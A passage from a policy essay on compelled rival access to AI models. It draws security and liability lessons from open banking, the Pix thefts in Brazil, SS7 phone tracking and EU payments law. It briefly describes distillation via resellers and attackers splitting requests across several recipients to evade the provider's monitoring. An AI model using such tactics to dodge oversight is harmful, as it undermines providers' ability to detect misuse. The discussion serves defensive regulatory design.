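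### One request from start to finish

Suppose that Maria, who banks in London, wants a budgeting app to track what she spends on food. Details vary between banks, but the request goes roughly as follows:

1. Maria tells the app which bank she uses and agrees that it may read her balance and a year of transactions.
2. The app connects to the bank with the certificate that proves its licence, and registers what Maria has agreed to.
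3. The app sends Maria to the bank's own app or website. She proves who she is with two different kinds of evidence, such as her phone and her fingerprint, which the law calls strong customer authentication. The budgeting app never sees a password.
4. Maria chooses which accounts to share, and the bank gives the budgeting app a single-use code.
5. The app exchanges the code for an access token, a string of characters that stands for Maria's permission. The token covers only the accounts and data she chose, and often expires within an hour. A longer-lived token lets the app ask for a new one without troubling her.
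6. The app sends an API call, such as a request for last week's transactions, with the token attached. The bank checks that the token belongs to this app, is still valid and covers the data requested.
7. The bank returns the transactions and records which firm asked, for whose data and when.
8. When Maria no longer wants the app, she withdraws her permission there or at the bank. The bank rejects the token from then on, and her other apps carry on working.

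British apps must also ask customers every 90 days whether they still agree.

Payments need narrower permission. Maria's approval covers one amount and one payee, and the bank must reject the payment if either changes. For recurring payments that vary in size, she can set a maximum for each payment and for each month.

A thief who breaks into the budgeting app can still steal the transactions it has stored, but can't use a read-only token to send money. The bank can also cancel all of the app's tokens without making anyone change a password.

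### What happened to fraud

*Open Banking Payments & Fraud Monitor* (Delesalle and Davey, 2026) compares open banking payments in the UK with a combination of online card payments and ordinary bank transfers. Its data came from banks that handle over 60% of open banking payments. Delesalle and Davey work for Open Banking Limited, which runs the UK's technical standards for open banking.

| UK, 2025 | Open banking | Wider industry |
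|---|---|---|
| Fraud as a share of payments | 0.017% | 0.043% |
| Fraud as a share of money paid | 0.035% | 0.026% |
| Average fraudulent payment | £785 | £266 |

Fraud was less common in open banking but took a larger share of the money. Delesalle and Davey suggest that people use open banking more for large payments, such as moving money into investments, whereas card payments include many small purchases. This explanation is plausible, but it does not account for the worsening figures during the year. In the first half of 2025, open banking also had the lower fraud rate by value, at 0.020% against 0.027%, according to FF News' *Open Banking Fraud Remains Significantly Lower Than Industry Average*. Its rate was about 0.060% in the last quarter and about 0.040% in the first quarter of 2026. (Delesalle and Davey print 0.40% for that quarter, but its two components, 0.034% and 0.006%, add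 up to 0.040%.) The share of payments that were fraudulent doubled in a year, from 0.012% to 0.024%.

These figures are weak evidence about the security of the connection. In more than two thirds of the cases, a fraudster tricked the customer into approving the payment. In one such scam, the victim receives a message offering a refund, follows a link to connect a bank account, and unknowingly approves a payment to the fraudster, while the API works as designed. Unauthorised fraud, where a criminal gets into the account, is a closer measure of the connection's security. It affected 0.007% of payments in early 2026, up from 0.003% a year before, but it includes cases where the criminal stole the customer's login.

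The comparison has other gaps. The industry's true fraud rate is probably higher than 0.043%, because the total includes transfers from some institutions that do not report their fraud. The figures cover only payments, so they would not include an app that sold its customers' transaction histories. There is also no reliable earlier fraud rate for screen scraping, because banks could not tell which logins came from apps.

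Two findings are more useful for designing a connection. Recurring payments with limits set by the customer had a fraud rate of 0.007%, compared with 0.026% for single payments. The limits may have helped, though many of these payments move money between a customer's own accounts, which is safer anyway. Some banks also told Delesalle and Davey that they had begun to reduce fraud by targeting particular third parties, which a bank can do only if it knows which firm is connecting.

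European figures are less specific because they combine transfers that customers made directly with those that third parties started, so they cannot be used to judge whether the APIs are secure. The ECB, the eurozone's central bank, counted €4.2 billion of payment fraud across the European Economic Area in 2024. Credit transfers accounted for €2.5 billion of this, but their fraud rate was only 0.001% by value, partly because they include very large business payments. Scams appear to be the main problem in Europe too. The European Banking Authority (EBA) found that users bore about 85% of losses on credit transfers, mainly because fraudsters had tricked them into paying.

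### Whether the connection works

In September 2026, British banks' open banking APIs were available 99.51% of the time on average, according to Open Banking Limited. That is about three and a half hours of downtime. A weighted average, which presumably gives busier banks more weight, was 99.79%. The banks answered over 2.9 billion calls successfully, typically in about a third of a second, and around 14 million calls failed.

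Average availability figures can hide a two-day outage at a small bank or a failure on payday. The EU rules therefore require a bank's API to be as available and as fast as the website its own customers use. An order compelling access to an AI model could apply the same standard by comparing the recipient's service with the provider's own products, hour by hour. This standard matters more in AI, because a budgeting app could go back to logging in through the bank's website if the API failed, but a code editor has no other way to reach a closed model.

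### The thefts through Pix

The worst failure happened in Brazil, in Pix, an instant payment system related to open banking but distinct from it. The country's central bank launched Pix in November 2020, and it carried nearly 80 billion payments in 2025, according to Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2026). Financial institutions send orders over a shared network and sign them with a private key, a secret number that proves where the orders came from. Some institutions connect to the network directly, while many smaller ones hire a technology firm to connect them.

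C&M Software was one of these firms. In March 2025 somebody approached one of its junior developers in a São Paulo bar and paid nearly $1,000 for the developer's login, according to Apura Cyber Intelligence's *Multi million dollar attack on the Brazilian financial system* (2025). From there the intruders obtained the keys of institutions that C&M served, according to LACNIC's *The Perfect Storm*. They could then send payment orders that looked genuine. At the end of June they took about R$813 million (some $150 million) from accounts that institutions use to manage Pix transfers, according to Bahia Notícias' *BC estuda limitar acesso ao Pix a instituições mais vulneráveis*, and converted much of it into cryptocurrencies.

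C&M's commercial director said the attackers had misused clients' credentials and the company's critical systems still worked (bne IntelliNews, *Cyber breach hits Brazil payment firm*, 2025). The central bank made C&M cut off the affected institutions, and several of its clients could not process payments until July 3. One victim, the financial firm BMP, said its customers had lost nothing and its collateral covered the loss. In October the police were still pursuing the thieves and obtained orders to freeze up to R$640 million in assets (Correio Braziliense, 2025).

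By then thieves had attacked another connecting firm, Sinqia. On August 29 it found unauthorised transactions worth about R$710 million at two of its clients, according to a filing by its parent company described in Infosecurity Magazine's *Brazilian Fintech Giant Sinqia Reveals $130m Heist Attempt*. Brazil's O Globo reported that the thieves had tried to take about R$380 million from one target, HSBC, and that the central bank had blocked R$350 million, according to Insurance Journal's *Cyberattack on Evertec’s Sinqia Hits HSBC, Others in Brazil* (2025). Thieves diverted about R$1.5 billion in 2025, including the C&M money, and the victims recovered part of it.

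Banco Central do Brasil points out that no attack on its own systems has ever succeeded, but the thieves didn't need to attack them because they could sign orders with genuine keys. C&M had also planned to keep its clients separate. *The security of Pix and PSTIs*, by wfintechs, reports that C&M's documents from 2020 describe a separate tunnel for each client, with the client's own certificates. The intruders still reached at least six institutions through C&M.

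### What the central bank now requires

In September 2025 the central bank capped Pix payments and other electronic transfers at R$15,000, or about $2,800, for institutions that connect through a technology firm or lack its authorisation. Ayres, in *Brazil's central bank enhances security of the financial system*, reports the governor's reasoning. The cap leaves 99% of companies' payments unaffected, but forces thieves to make many small transfers in place of a few large ones. To take R$813 million under the cap, they would need:

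R$813,000,000 ÷ R$15,000 = 54,200 payments

The central bank's settlement system automatically rejects any transfer above a set limit. Stealing a large sum would therefore require many transfers, which would take longer and give the victim's bank a better chance of noticing.

An institution can escape the cap if its technology firm obtains accreditation and an independent auditor confirms four things, which Banco Central do Brasil's *Fórum Pix* (2025) sets out. The institution must:

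- keep its signing keys from the technology firm;
- check that nobody has altered an order before signing it;
- use different certificates for testing and for live payments;
- use different certificates for signing orders and for opening the connection.

The condition on signing keys addresses the C&M theft most directly. If the technology firm never holds a client's key, thieves who buy a login from an employee cannot use it to forge that client's orders.

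Later rules tightened the requirements for both payment institutions and technology firms. The institutions must isolate Pix from their other systems, protect it with multi-factor authentication and undergo an independent penetration test every year, according to RegAlert's *Resolução BCB 538* (2025). The technology firms need at least R$15 million in capital, independent audits and a plan for closing down without disrupting their clients, according to RegAlert's *Resolução BCB 547* (2026). The central bank gave these firms eight months to adapt instead of four, but kept the cap on their clients until it accredits the firms, according to SB24Horas. Since December 2025, it has also warned institutions about unusual movements in their settlement accounts and let them lock those accounts themselves.

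The attacks continued. In January 2026 Banco do Nordeste suspended Pix after an attack on an outside provider, and BTG Pactual, a large investment bank, later did the same after an $18 million attack, according to The Paypers' *BTG Pactual suspends Pix following USD 18 million hacking attack*. Nobody has published enough to show whether either loss was smaller than it would have been a year earlier, and the cap may not have applied to BTG.

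In July 2026 the central bank still could not promptly restrict an institution that had failed to install mandatory security controls. It had to open penalty proceedings, which are slow and usually end in court, an unnamed official told the news agency Folhapress for the article on Bahia Notícias. The central bank was considering new powers to limit the hours, days or amounts of such an institution's payments. An AI order should give its monitor a similar power from the start, so that it can lower a careless recipient's limits while the dispute continues.

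### How far Pix resembles compelled access

Open banking APIs played little part in Pix when the thefts took place. Of the nearly 80 billion payments in 2025, customers started only 64.5 million through such APIs, or about 0.08%. The thieves used the channel between institutions to take the institutions' own money. They did not abuse any customer's consent or steal any access token, so the thefts do not show that open banking is unsafe.

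They still matter for compelled access because the technology firms filled a need that wider access had created. The central bank required the largest banks to join Pix and opened it to much smaller institutions, many of which could not afford their own connection. Firms like C&M connected them, and each came to hold the means to act for many clients. An order that opens a frontier model to small companies would probably create the same kind of business.

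### Tokens for access to a model

Limited, expiring tokens transfer well to API access. A developer's ordinary API key works much like a password, because anyone who has it can use it, often until somebody cancels it. Many developers already let customers restrict what a key can do or spend. An order could go further and require tokens with the following limits:

| Limit | Open banking | Access to a rival's model |
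|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | One licensed app | One approved recipient |
| What it opens | Chosen accounts, or one payment | One model, with no fine-tuning unless the order includes it |
| How much | The approved amount | A maximum number of requests per hour |
| How long | Often an hour or less | An hour, with automatic renewal |

The hourly maximum would probably give more protection than the expiry time. A thief who copies a token needs the recipient's certificate to use it, and can use it only until it expires. But a thief inside the recipient's systems, like the intruders at C&M, could keep renewing the token as the recipient does.

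A bank can also enforce the second limit more precisely than an AI developer can. Reading a balance and sending money are separate functions, so the bank's software can allow one and refuse the other. A model handles nearly everything through a single function. A request to find the flaw in a piece of code may come from its owner or from somebody who plans to attack it, and a token can't allow one request while blocking the other. The provider still needs safeguards that assess the request itself, and these will sometimes make errors.

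### Why consent does not transfer

Consent suits open banking because the customer's own money and data are at stake. If she trusts the wrong app, she is the main person harmed, and the law may entitle her to a refund. But if a programmer uses OpenAI's model through Cursor to break into a hospital's network, only the programmer and Cursor have accepted the terms of use. The hospital and its patients are harmed without having had any chance to consent or refuse.

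The court or regulator should therefore decide which uses by outsiders are too dangerous, prohibit them in the order, and let the provider screen requests against that list. If the provider decided alone, it could ban whatever its rival does best. The recipient has less reason than the provider to be strict.

Consent would still be relevant if a recipient wanted to import a user's past conversations from another chatbot. The user could approve the transfer in much the same way that Maria approves the budgeting app. But the conversations may contain a colleague's medical history or a friend's address, and those people would not see the request.

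### Keeping the intermediary from becoming the weak point

Intermediaries have already weakened controls on AI models. The Chinese laboratories that Anthropic accused of distillation bought their access from resellers, which mixed the laboratories' requests with other customers' traffic. An approved intermediary would be much safer, but a cloud company that sponsors fifty start-ups would still be an attractive target, and one of its employees could sell a login, as the C&M developer did.

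The Brazilian rule on signing keys suggests a remedy. The cloud company could hold the credentials that open the connection to the provider, while each start-up signs its own requests with a key that the cloud company never sees. The provider would accept a request only if it had both the credentials and the signature. Signing does not hide the contents, so the cloud company could still read each request and screen it for misuse, but it could not forge one. A start-up with poor security might have its key stolen, but the thief would get only that start-up's access.

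The order should also set a limit for each start-up and a combined limit for the cloud company that is lower than the sum of the fifty individual limits. The start-ups will rarely all be busy at once, so the combined limit should rarely restrict them, but a thief who gained access to many of them would hit it early.

Recipients also need a second way to connect. When C&M failed, institutions that had done nothing wrong lost service for days. A start-up whose only sponsor is suspended could lose its customers in that time, so the order should let it register with two sponsors. Brazil's R$15 million capital requirement makes it more likely that a connecting firm can pay for good security, but it may leave fewer firms, each serving more clients, which would make a second sponsor harder to find.

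### What nobody can reverse

Banks have several chances to stop a bad payment. In Brazil, the sender's bank can hold a suspicious Pix transfer for 30 minutes during business hours and for an hour at other times. The recipient's bank can freeze the money for up to 72 hours. Since 2026, institutions have been able to trace stolen money beyond the first account that received it and block it there. If the O Globo figures are right, the central bank stopped about 92% of the attempted theft from HSBC.

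A provider can stop a dangerous answer only before the user receives it. If a model explains how to break into a common type of router, the user can save the explanation, and closing the account does not delete that copy. The router's maker can fix the flaw, but some owners will not install the fix for months.

The same difference limits what a cap can do. Brazil's cap works because thieves need thousands of payments to steal a large sum. Distillation also takes many requests, so an hourly maximum would slow it down. But one explanation of a serious flaw may be enough for an attack, and a recipient could get that explanation using a tiny fraction of its allowance.

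For a restricted model, an order could copy the Brazilian delay and let the provider hold a suspicious answer for up to an hour while a person reviews it. That delay would usually be acceptable to a security company searching hospital software for flaws, but a programmer using a code editor needs answers immediately, so the provider would have to rely on automatic filters. A court that orders access for a code editor like Cursor should therefore let the provider supply a version of the model without its most dangerous abilities, as long as the provider's own code editor uses the same version.

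## Protecting the shared system: lessons from telephone networks

Tokens and certificates protect the connection between one provider and one recipient. They do less for everyone else who relies on the same system, as telephone companies have found. Telephone networks find subscribers, route calls and deliver texts by exchanging messages under Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), which dates from 1975. Engineers designed SS7 for a small group of carriers that trusted one another, but the group later grew to include companies that spied on people through their phones.

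### How SS7 finds a phone

Suppose that a London subscriber lands in Madrid and her sister calls her from home:

1. When she switches her phone on, the Spanish network tells her home network that she has arrived.
2. Her sister's call reaches the home network, which asks the Spanish network how to route it.
3. The Spanish network replies, and her phone rings.

These messages carry no speech and travel over a separate network. Heim explains in *Signaling System Seven* that this stops a call to a busy number from tying up a voice line.

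The system works only if networks can request a phone's location from one another, and a spy can send the same requests. SS7's designers assumed that anyone able to send a message was a trustworthy operator, according to *Global Titles and Mobile Network Security* (2025), a decision by the UK communications regulator, Ofcom. The network that receives a message can read the sender's address but cannot verify who is using it. Operators now run firewalls to block suspicious messages, but these cannot block everything a spy might send, because some abusive messages are of the same type as those that roaming requires.

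### How the trusted group grew

From 1986 the FCC required large American telephone companies to open basic network functions to outside firms that sold services such as voicemail. In 1989 the National Research Council warned that this would make the networks more vulnerable. More users would mean more hostile ones, and users would learn how the network's software worked. The Council had no commercial stake in the matter, unlike AT&T, which had often said similar things about outside equipment.

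The 1996 Telecommunications Act went further, requiring incumbents to open parts of their networks, including signalling, to competitors. The FCC considered access to signalling critical for local competition. According to Heim, competitors served less than 1% of American lines in 1995 and more than 16% by the end of 2003.

Mobile roaming enlarged the group much more. Over a thousand mobile operators now exchange signalling messages, according to *Bad Connection*, an investigation for the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab (Miller and Lange, 2026). Other companies also connect, for example to send bulk texts or check whether a phone number is in use. Some of them send signalling messages on behalf of their own customers.

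Outsiders can also send messages that appear to other networks to come from an operator. A few operators make this possible by leasing out global titles, which are mobile numbers set aside as network addresses. Ofcom found eight operators in the UK and the Crown Dependencies (Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man) with 85 such arrangements, covering 75 companies. Many of these companies had lawful uses for the addresses, such as running a mobile service on another company's masts, but others appear to have been in the surveillance business.

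### What the intruders did

Most of the documented abuse is location tracking. Ofcom cites press reports that a surveillance company used addresses leased from Channel Islands operators, among others, to try to find Princess Latifa al-Maktoum as she fled her father, the ruler of Dubai. In another reported case, someone used leased addresses to extract location and other data from a Mexican journalist's phone. The journalist was murdered the next day, although the timing alone does not prove that the killers used the data.

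Intruders also intercept texts, including the login codes that banks and social media companies send. In 2017 O2-Telefónica in Germany confirmed that thieves had diverted its customers' bank codes and emptied their accounts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told Ofcom that intruders had abused British addresses to track people and intercept login codes, in the UK and abroad.

The scale is hard to establish because victims rarely find out. Miller and Lange linked one group to more than 15,700 attempts to locate phones since October 2022, though a firewall blocked the attempt they examined most closely. Exposure did little to deter the group. The Citizen Lab publicly identified one of its Swedish addresses in 2023, and over 1,700 more attacks had come from that address by April 2025. Miller and Lange caution that an operator whose address appears in an attack may have had no part in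 it.

### Why Ofcom banned leasing

British addresses were attractive because foreign networks tended to trust them. Enea, a company that supplies signalling firewalls, ranked the UK's +44 country code sixth in the world for the severity of the threats the company saw between January 2020 and February 2024.

Ofcom first considered whether better vetting would be enough. In March 2023 the GSMA, the mobile industry's trade body, had published a code of conduct that told operators to investigate their tenants, route tenants' messages through the operators' own networks and allow each tenant only the message types it needed. Two years later, no operator that leased addresses had signed it. Of seven that Ofcom asked about the code, four had ignored it, two had adopted parts of it and one was still implementing it.

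Even good vetting had limits. Enea's data linked the four largest lessors to malicious messages, including the one with the most thorough checks. Ofcom also identified a problem with incentives, because the operator collects the rent while the harm usually falls on other networks and their customers.

In April 2025 Ofcom banned new leases immediately. It gave existing leases a year to end, with six more months for two groups of users facing difficult technical changes. It also stopped companies from creating addresses from numbers an operator had passed on to them. Some operators had proposed a milder rule, under which Ofcom would approve each tenant and ban only subletting. Ofcom rejected this because its evidence of misuse concerned the direct tenants, and because it did not think approving every lease was practical.

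The ban does not apply to operators in the Crown Dependencies, which have their own regulators, and it cannot stop abuse from other countries. Leasing also explained only part of the abuse of British addresses. About 40% of the malicious +44 addresses in Enea's examples came from known lessors. Around 30% belonged to four operators that had told Ofcom they did not lease any, so they had either misused the addresses themselves or leased them out after all. Another quarter used numbers that Ofcom had already withdrawn, often because the operator had gone out of business.

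### The American position

The FCC has been slower to act. Its advisory council on communications security (CSRIC, 2017) reported that attackers were exploiting the old trust between carriers. In 2024, the FCC gave carriers until April to describe how they prevented location tracking through SS7 and Diameter, its counterpart in 4G networks (*Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Requests Comment on Implementation of Measures*, 2024). It also asked for details of incidents since 2018, including the attackers' identities if known (Schneier, *Maybe the Phone System Surveillance Vulnerabilities Will Be Fixed*, 2024). Senator Ron Wyden has asked for a federal cybersecurity report on weaknesses in both systems, according to CyberScoop. As far as public reports show, the FCC had not banned leasing or adopted binding rules against this kind of tracking by early December 2026.

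### How much the access mandates are to blame

Nobody has measured how much of the abuse resulted from access mandates, but the documented cases point mostly to other causes. The British operators leased out their addresses for money, and no regulator forced them to. Another group of attacks came from addresses owned by Gmobile, an operator that belongs to Vietnam's Ministry of Public Security and did not need competition law to get onto the network. None of the cases described here involves an American competitor that gained access to signalling under the 1996 Act.

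Mandates are still partly to blame. CSRIC found that more interconnection among different kinds of companies had contributed to the attacks. Mandates can also create demand for leased addresses. In 2006, for instance, Spain's regulator required mobile networks to host virtual operators, some of which need their own network addresses.

The most reasonable reading is that SS7's old design made the abuse possible, commercial resale let in many of the known abusers, and access mandates enlarged a group that had no defence against its own members. SS7 is therefore better evidence that a court should decide who can connect, and how the provider will check them, before it orders access to AI models. Opponents of compelled access cannot cite it as proof that opening a network to rivals leads to spying.

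### The entrances built for wiretapping

The law also requires telephone networks to have access points for the state. In the United States, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 requires carriers to be able to carry out court-ordered wiretaps, and many other countries have similar laws. These access points serve the police and intelligence agencies, so they are not evidence about whether rivals can be trusted. They are relevant here only because a required access point attracts intruders.

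In 2004 and 2005, intruders listened to more than 100 phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including those of the prime minister, Kostas Karamanlis, and several of his ministers. The intruders turned on wiretapping functions that were built into Vodafone's Ericsson switches but that Vodafone was not using. Prevelakis and Spinellis (2007), who reconstructed the case, explain that Vodafone had not bought the companion system that manages authorised wiretaps, so it had no record of authorised wiretaps to compare with those running on its switches. It discovered the intrusion only after some customers' texts failed to arrive. Greece's communications privacy authority later fined Vodafone €76 million.

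The American case is larger but less clear. In 2024 the public learned that a group of hackers known as Salt Typhoon, which Miller and Lange list as affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, had broken into American telephone companies. The White House counted nine victims by the end of that year. In November 2024 the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, confirmed that the hackers had:

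- stolen customers' call records;
- compromised the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics;
- copied some information that was subject to court-ordered law enforcement requests.

The third item supports press reports that the hackers reached systems used for wiretapping. But the agencies did not say in their statement that the hackers entered the networks through those systems, so the case is not proof that they did.

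In January 2025 the FCC ruled that the 1994 Act itself requires carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. Under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling that November and chose to rely on carriers' voluntary commitments instead.

The Greek case offers the more practical lesson for AI. If a provider builds a special access route for rivals before any rival has qualified, nobody will use it and perhaps nobody will monitor it. An order should let the provider keep the route disabled until the first recipient is certified, and disable it again whenever no recipient needs it. The provider should also keep a separate record of who may use the route, so that an auditor can check actual use against that record.

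### What changes with a model API

SS7, the signalling system that connects telephone networks, has no built-in way to verify who sent a message. A model API avoids this flaw because the provider can check a credential on every request. Model weights are worse than SS7 in this respect, because the provider can't check requests to a copy that someone else runs.

| | SS7 | Model API | Copy of the weights |
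|---|---|---|---|
| Who is asking? | The network sees an address that somebody else may be using | The provider checks each request and knows which account sent it | The developer sees no requests |
| How can an abuser be stopped? | Each network blocks the address separately | The provider closes the account | The developer has nothing to close |
| Who has to improve the checks? | Over a thousand operators | The provider | Every holder of a copy, if willing |

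But authentication shows which account sent a request, not who wrote it. A recipient's account may carry requests from a million programmers, from an intruder in its systems or from a company it has quietly resold access to. Each recipient therefore becomes part of the provider's security boundary, the set of people and machines whose failure can let an intruder in.

#### Keeping recipients at the outer gate

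What the order means by equal access determines how far inside that boundary a recipient gets. A developer's own code editor may connect to the model from inside the company's network, where the connection is faster and goes through fewer checks. If a rival must get the same connection, an intruder in the rival's systems could get close to the weights and other customers' data.

The FCC dealt with a similar problem after 1986, when outside firms wanted to use the telephone companies' internal operations systems. It let the companies offer indirect access, as long as their own competing services used it too. An AI order could likewise limit the rival to the public API and require the developer's competing product to use the same API. The developer would lose some speed, but it would have a strong reason to keep the API fast and reliable.

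The provider also needs to monitor traffic across recipients. Phone trackers spread their messages over several operators' addresses, so that each operator sees only a few. Someone planning a cyberattack could similarly split the work among three code editors, none of which would notice anything unusual. Only the provider could connect the requests. The order should let the provider's security staff compare traffic from different recipients, but forbid them to share what they learn with its product teams.

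### Controlling resale

Resale defeats vetting because the provider checks one company and then unknowingly serves others. The distillation campaigns against Claude relied on resale. A company with compelled access would face the same temptation as the operators that leased out addresses, because it would collect the fee while the provider and the public bore most of the risk.

A total ban on resale would not work for ordinary models, because nearly every product built on a model passes on some access to it. When a programmer types a question into Cursor, Cursor is in a sense reselling OpenAI's or Anthropic's model. The order has to distinguish this kind of product from resale of the connection itself. A clause could read: "The recipient may offer the model only within the products named in its application. It may not give its credentials to anyone else, or sell a service that mainly forwards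 other companies' requests to the model."

Suppose that Cursor then lets business customers connect their own software to the model through its account. Those customers could build and sell their own products, and soon neither Cursor nor the provider would know who was using the model. Cursor should need the monitor's permission to offer this feature, even if it describes the feature as part of its code editor. The monitor could allow it on condition that Cursor identifies each business customer and those customers do not resell access.

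A cloud company that sponsors start-ups also resells access, but it names each start-up in advance and the provider can tell their requests apart. Ofcom rejected a comparable system for leased addresses because it thought case-by-case approval would be impractical and a poor use of its resources. An AI monitor might find this easier because every request passes through the provider's servers, where an auditor can check whether the traffic fits the approved use.

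Even so, banning resale will not catch a recipient that itself misuses the model. In Ofcom's evidence, the direct tenants were the problem, so the provider has to monitor approved recipients as well as look for hidden ones. For a model with restricted release, the order should prohibit resale except by a sponsor the monitor has approved.

### Improving security later

SS7 shows how long it takes to add checks to a system that many companies already use. German researchers showed publicly in December 2014 that outsiders could listen to calls and read texts, but more than ten years passed before Ofcom banned leasing. British operators have promised to switch off their 2G and 3G networks by 2033, but they will still need SS7 afterwards for customers roaming in countries with older networks.

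Diameter, a better-designed protocol, did not solve the problem either. It supports encryption and lets networks verify one another, but operators have largely failed to use these protections, according to Miller and Lange. Many phones also register with 3G and 4G networks at the same time, so an attacker who fails on one can try the other.

A model provider can tighten its API much faster, unless the order prevents it. If a judgment describes the connection in detail and lasts six years, like the one against Google, the provider might have to return to court to replace an outdated login method. The order should specify what the connection must achieve and leave the technology open. It could let the provider introduce stronger checks on 30 days' notice, or immediately in an emergency, if the provider's own competing products must pass them too.

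Recipients should also have to give up the old login method by a fixed date, because as long as the provider accepts it from one recipient, a thief can use it too. A company whose code editor depends on the old method will ask for more time, and a court may be inclined to agree. A short extension with a much lower usage limit would be safer than an open-ended exemption.

### Why weights are harder to protect

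None of these measures works once a recipient has the weights. If it resells a copy, the buyer does not need an account that the developer could close. Telephone networks, by contrast, can at least block an SS7 address once they know someone is abusing it.

The developer might regain some control by encrypting the weights so that they run only inside special processors that check each user's credentials and prevent copying. But in 2025 academic researchers broke the protections on processors from several leading makers by tampering with the machines, and a recipient that keeps the machines in its own building could do the same. The arrangement would be safer if an independent cloud company kept the machines. The recipient would then send requests to that company's servers, much as it would with an API.

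## Deciding who pays when access causes harm

Even a well-protected connection will sometimes fail, so an access order should specify in advance who bears the loss. A provider will resist connecting its rivals if it must pay for their mistakes, but it has less reason to watch for trouble if it never pays. European payments law is the most developed model because banks there must serve third parties with which they have no contract.

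### One stolen payment

Suppose that Jonas, who banks in Munich, uses a payment-initiation firm to pay online shops. On Monday he finds that somebody has used the firm to send €1,000 from his account to a stranger. Under PSD2, the claim goes as follows:

1. Jonas tells his bank. He does not have to find out who was at fault or deal with the payment firm.
2. The bank refunds him by the end of Tuesday.
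3. The bank asks the payment firm to reimburse it. The firm has to prove that its own part of the process worked, with proper authentication, accurate records and no technical fault.
4. If the firm cannot prove this, it owes the bank the €1,000 and any other loss that the refund caused.
5. If the firm cannot afford to pay, its compulsory insurance should.

The bank can delay the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect Jonas himself of fraud and reports them to the authorities. It cannot delay because he was careless, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Payment services* (2026). In that case, a woman in Poland who was selling something online followed a fake link and typed her login details into a copy of her bank's website. A thief took about €700, and the bank refused a refund because it considered her grossly negligent. In October 2026 the Court ruled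 that the bank had to refund her first and could then try to recover the money, but would have to prove gross negligence.

Making the bank pay first gives it a reason to strengthen its login checks. It also gives the bank a reason to dislike third parties, because it bears the loss if one of them goes bankrupt. Putting the burden of proof on the payment firm gives that firm a reason to keep good records. A bank cannot see inside the firm's systems, so if the bank had to prove fault, a firm with poor records would often escape liability. If the firm proves that its part worked, the bank bears the loss, which probably happens often because customers usually verify their identity on the bank's own page.

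Insurance helps the bank recover its money when a payment-initiation firm can't pay a claim itself. Fifty claims like Jonas's would use up the €50,000 in capital that such a firm needs. The EBA's formula for minimum cover takes account of the firm's size and risk, so a growing firm has to buy more. An insurer that charges careless firms higher premiums also helps the regulator discourage carelessness, although a firm with full cover may become less careful.

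Account-information firms' insurance covers unauthorised access to customers' data. This risk is closer to the problem with AI, because a leaked bank statement has no fixed value that someone can refund.

### What the new EU regulation changes

A new Payment Services Regulation will replace these parts of PSD2. The agreed text, issued by the Council of the European Union (2026), keeps the same chain for Jonas's payment, and banks still cannot insist on a contract with the third party. It changes several other rules:

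| Situation | PSD2 | New regulation |
|---|---|---|
| The bank suspects that the customer was grossly negligent | It refunds at once and may reclaim the money later | It may investigate for up to 15 business days before refunding or refusing |
| A fraudster posing as the bank tricks a consumer into paying | The consumer usually bears the loss | The bank refunds the full amount, unless the consumer was fraudulent or grossly negligent |
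| A technology supplier fails to support the required login checks | The supplier's contract decides what it owes | The supplier pays for direct losses in proportion to its failure, up to the amount of the payment |
| The customer is slow to report a payment | The claim expires after 13 months | The claim expires after 18 months |

The first change would reverse the result of the Polish case. But the regulation repeats the duty to refund by the next business day in a separate provision for payments made through a third party, and that provision omits the exception for gross negligence. A court may have to decide whether Jonas's bank could rely on the exception.

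The impersonation refund covers only victims deceived by someone pretending to be their own bank, and they must report the fraud to the police. Consumers who pay someone posing as a relative or a courier still bear the loss, as The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) notes.

A bank's liability will depend more on how well it looks for fraud. A bank without appropriate fraud prevention will have to cover its customers' losses, according to William Fry's *PSR PSD3 EU payment services legislation is agreed*. Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* describes a similar link between monitoring and refunds. An AI access order could also tie liability to monitoring, since only the provider can monitor all its recipients.

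The regulation is not yet law. The Council adopted it on October 29 by 27 votes to none (Berryman, 2026, *Two EU sites, two clocks*). The Portugal Brief reported that the European Parliament's economic committee approved it on December 1 and that Parliament has listed a final vote for December 14. Most of the regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so if Parliament approves it on schedule, banks will follow the Polish ruling until about the end of 2028.

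### The American gap

The section 1033 rule of 2024 required American banks to share customers' data, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau left existing law to determine who pays if a recipient loses it. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the bank must refund most unauthorised transfers. A customer who reports a stolen card or login within two business days bears at most $50, and one who reports later may bear $500 or more. Federal data-security rules also apply to many apps, but a bank that wants an app to repay it must rely mainly on a private contract or sue for negligence.

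The data banks had to share included account details that can be used to take payments. If thieves stole these details from an app and emptied accounts, the banks would have to refund customers and then seek repayment from the app's company. Banks had been negotiating promises of compensation from the companies that collect data for apps, but a bank that must share has less power to demand them. Forcht Bank and two banking associations sued on the day the rule came out. They called the rule's treatment of third-party risk "fundamentally unsafe" and objected that banks could not charge for access, according to Patomak's *CFPB Initiates New Rulemaking for Section 1033*.

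The objection about risk is strong because the rule made banks admit firms they might otherwise have turned away, without any equivalent of Europe's right to repayment, reversed burden of proof or compulsory insurance. The objection about fees is separate, because a fee that pays for running an API does not compensate a customer whose data leaks unless the bank sets some of it aside for losses.

The bureau later sided with the banks in court, as Covington's *Funding Haze and Deregulatory Pursuits* (2026) noted. In August 2025 it asked for comments on subjects including fees, data security and liability for breaches, according to American Banker's *CFPB revamps 1033 open banking rule with new focus on fees*. It considered issuing a replacement rule without public comment, then reportedly chose full notice-and-comment rulemaking (Cooley's *Reports Suggest CFPB Plans Full Notice-and-Comment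 Rulemaking*).

The last reported step came in August 2026, when the bureau sent its proposal to the White House for review without releasing the text. The proposal may let banks charge after a number of free requests, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026). After the review, the bureau must publish the proposal and take comments (LexBlog's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review* (2026)). It still cannot enforce the 2024 rule, so American banks and apps allocate losses by contract.

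### Protection for firms that have to share

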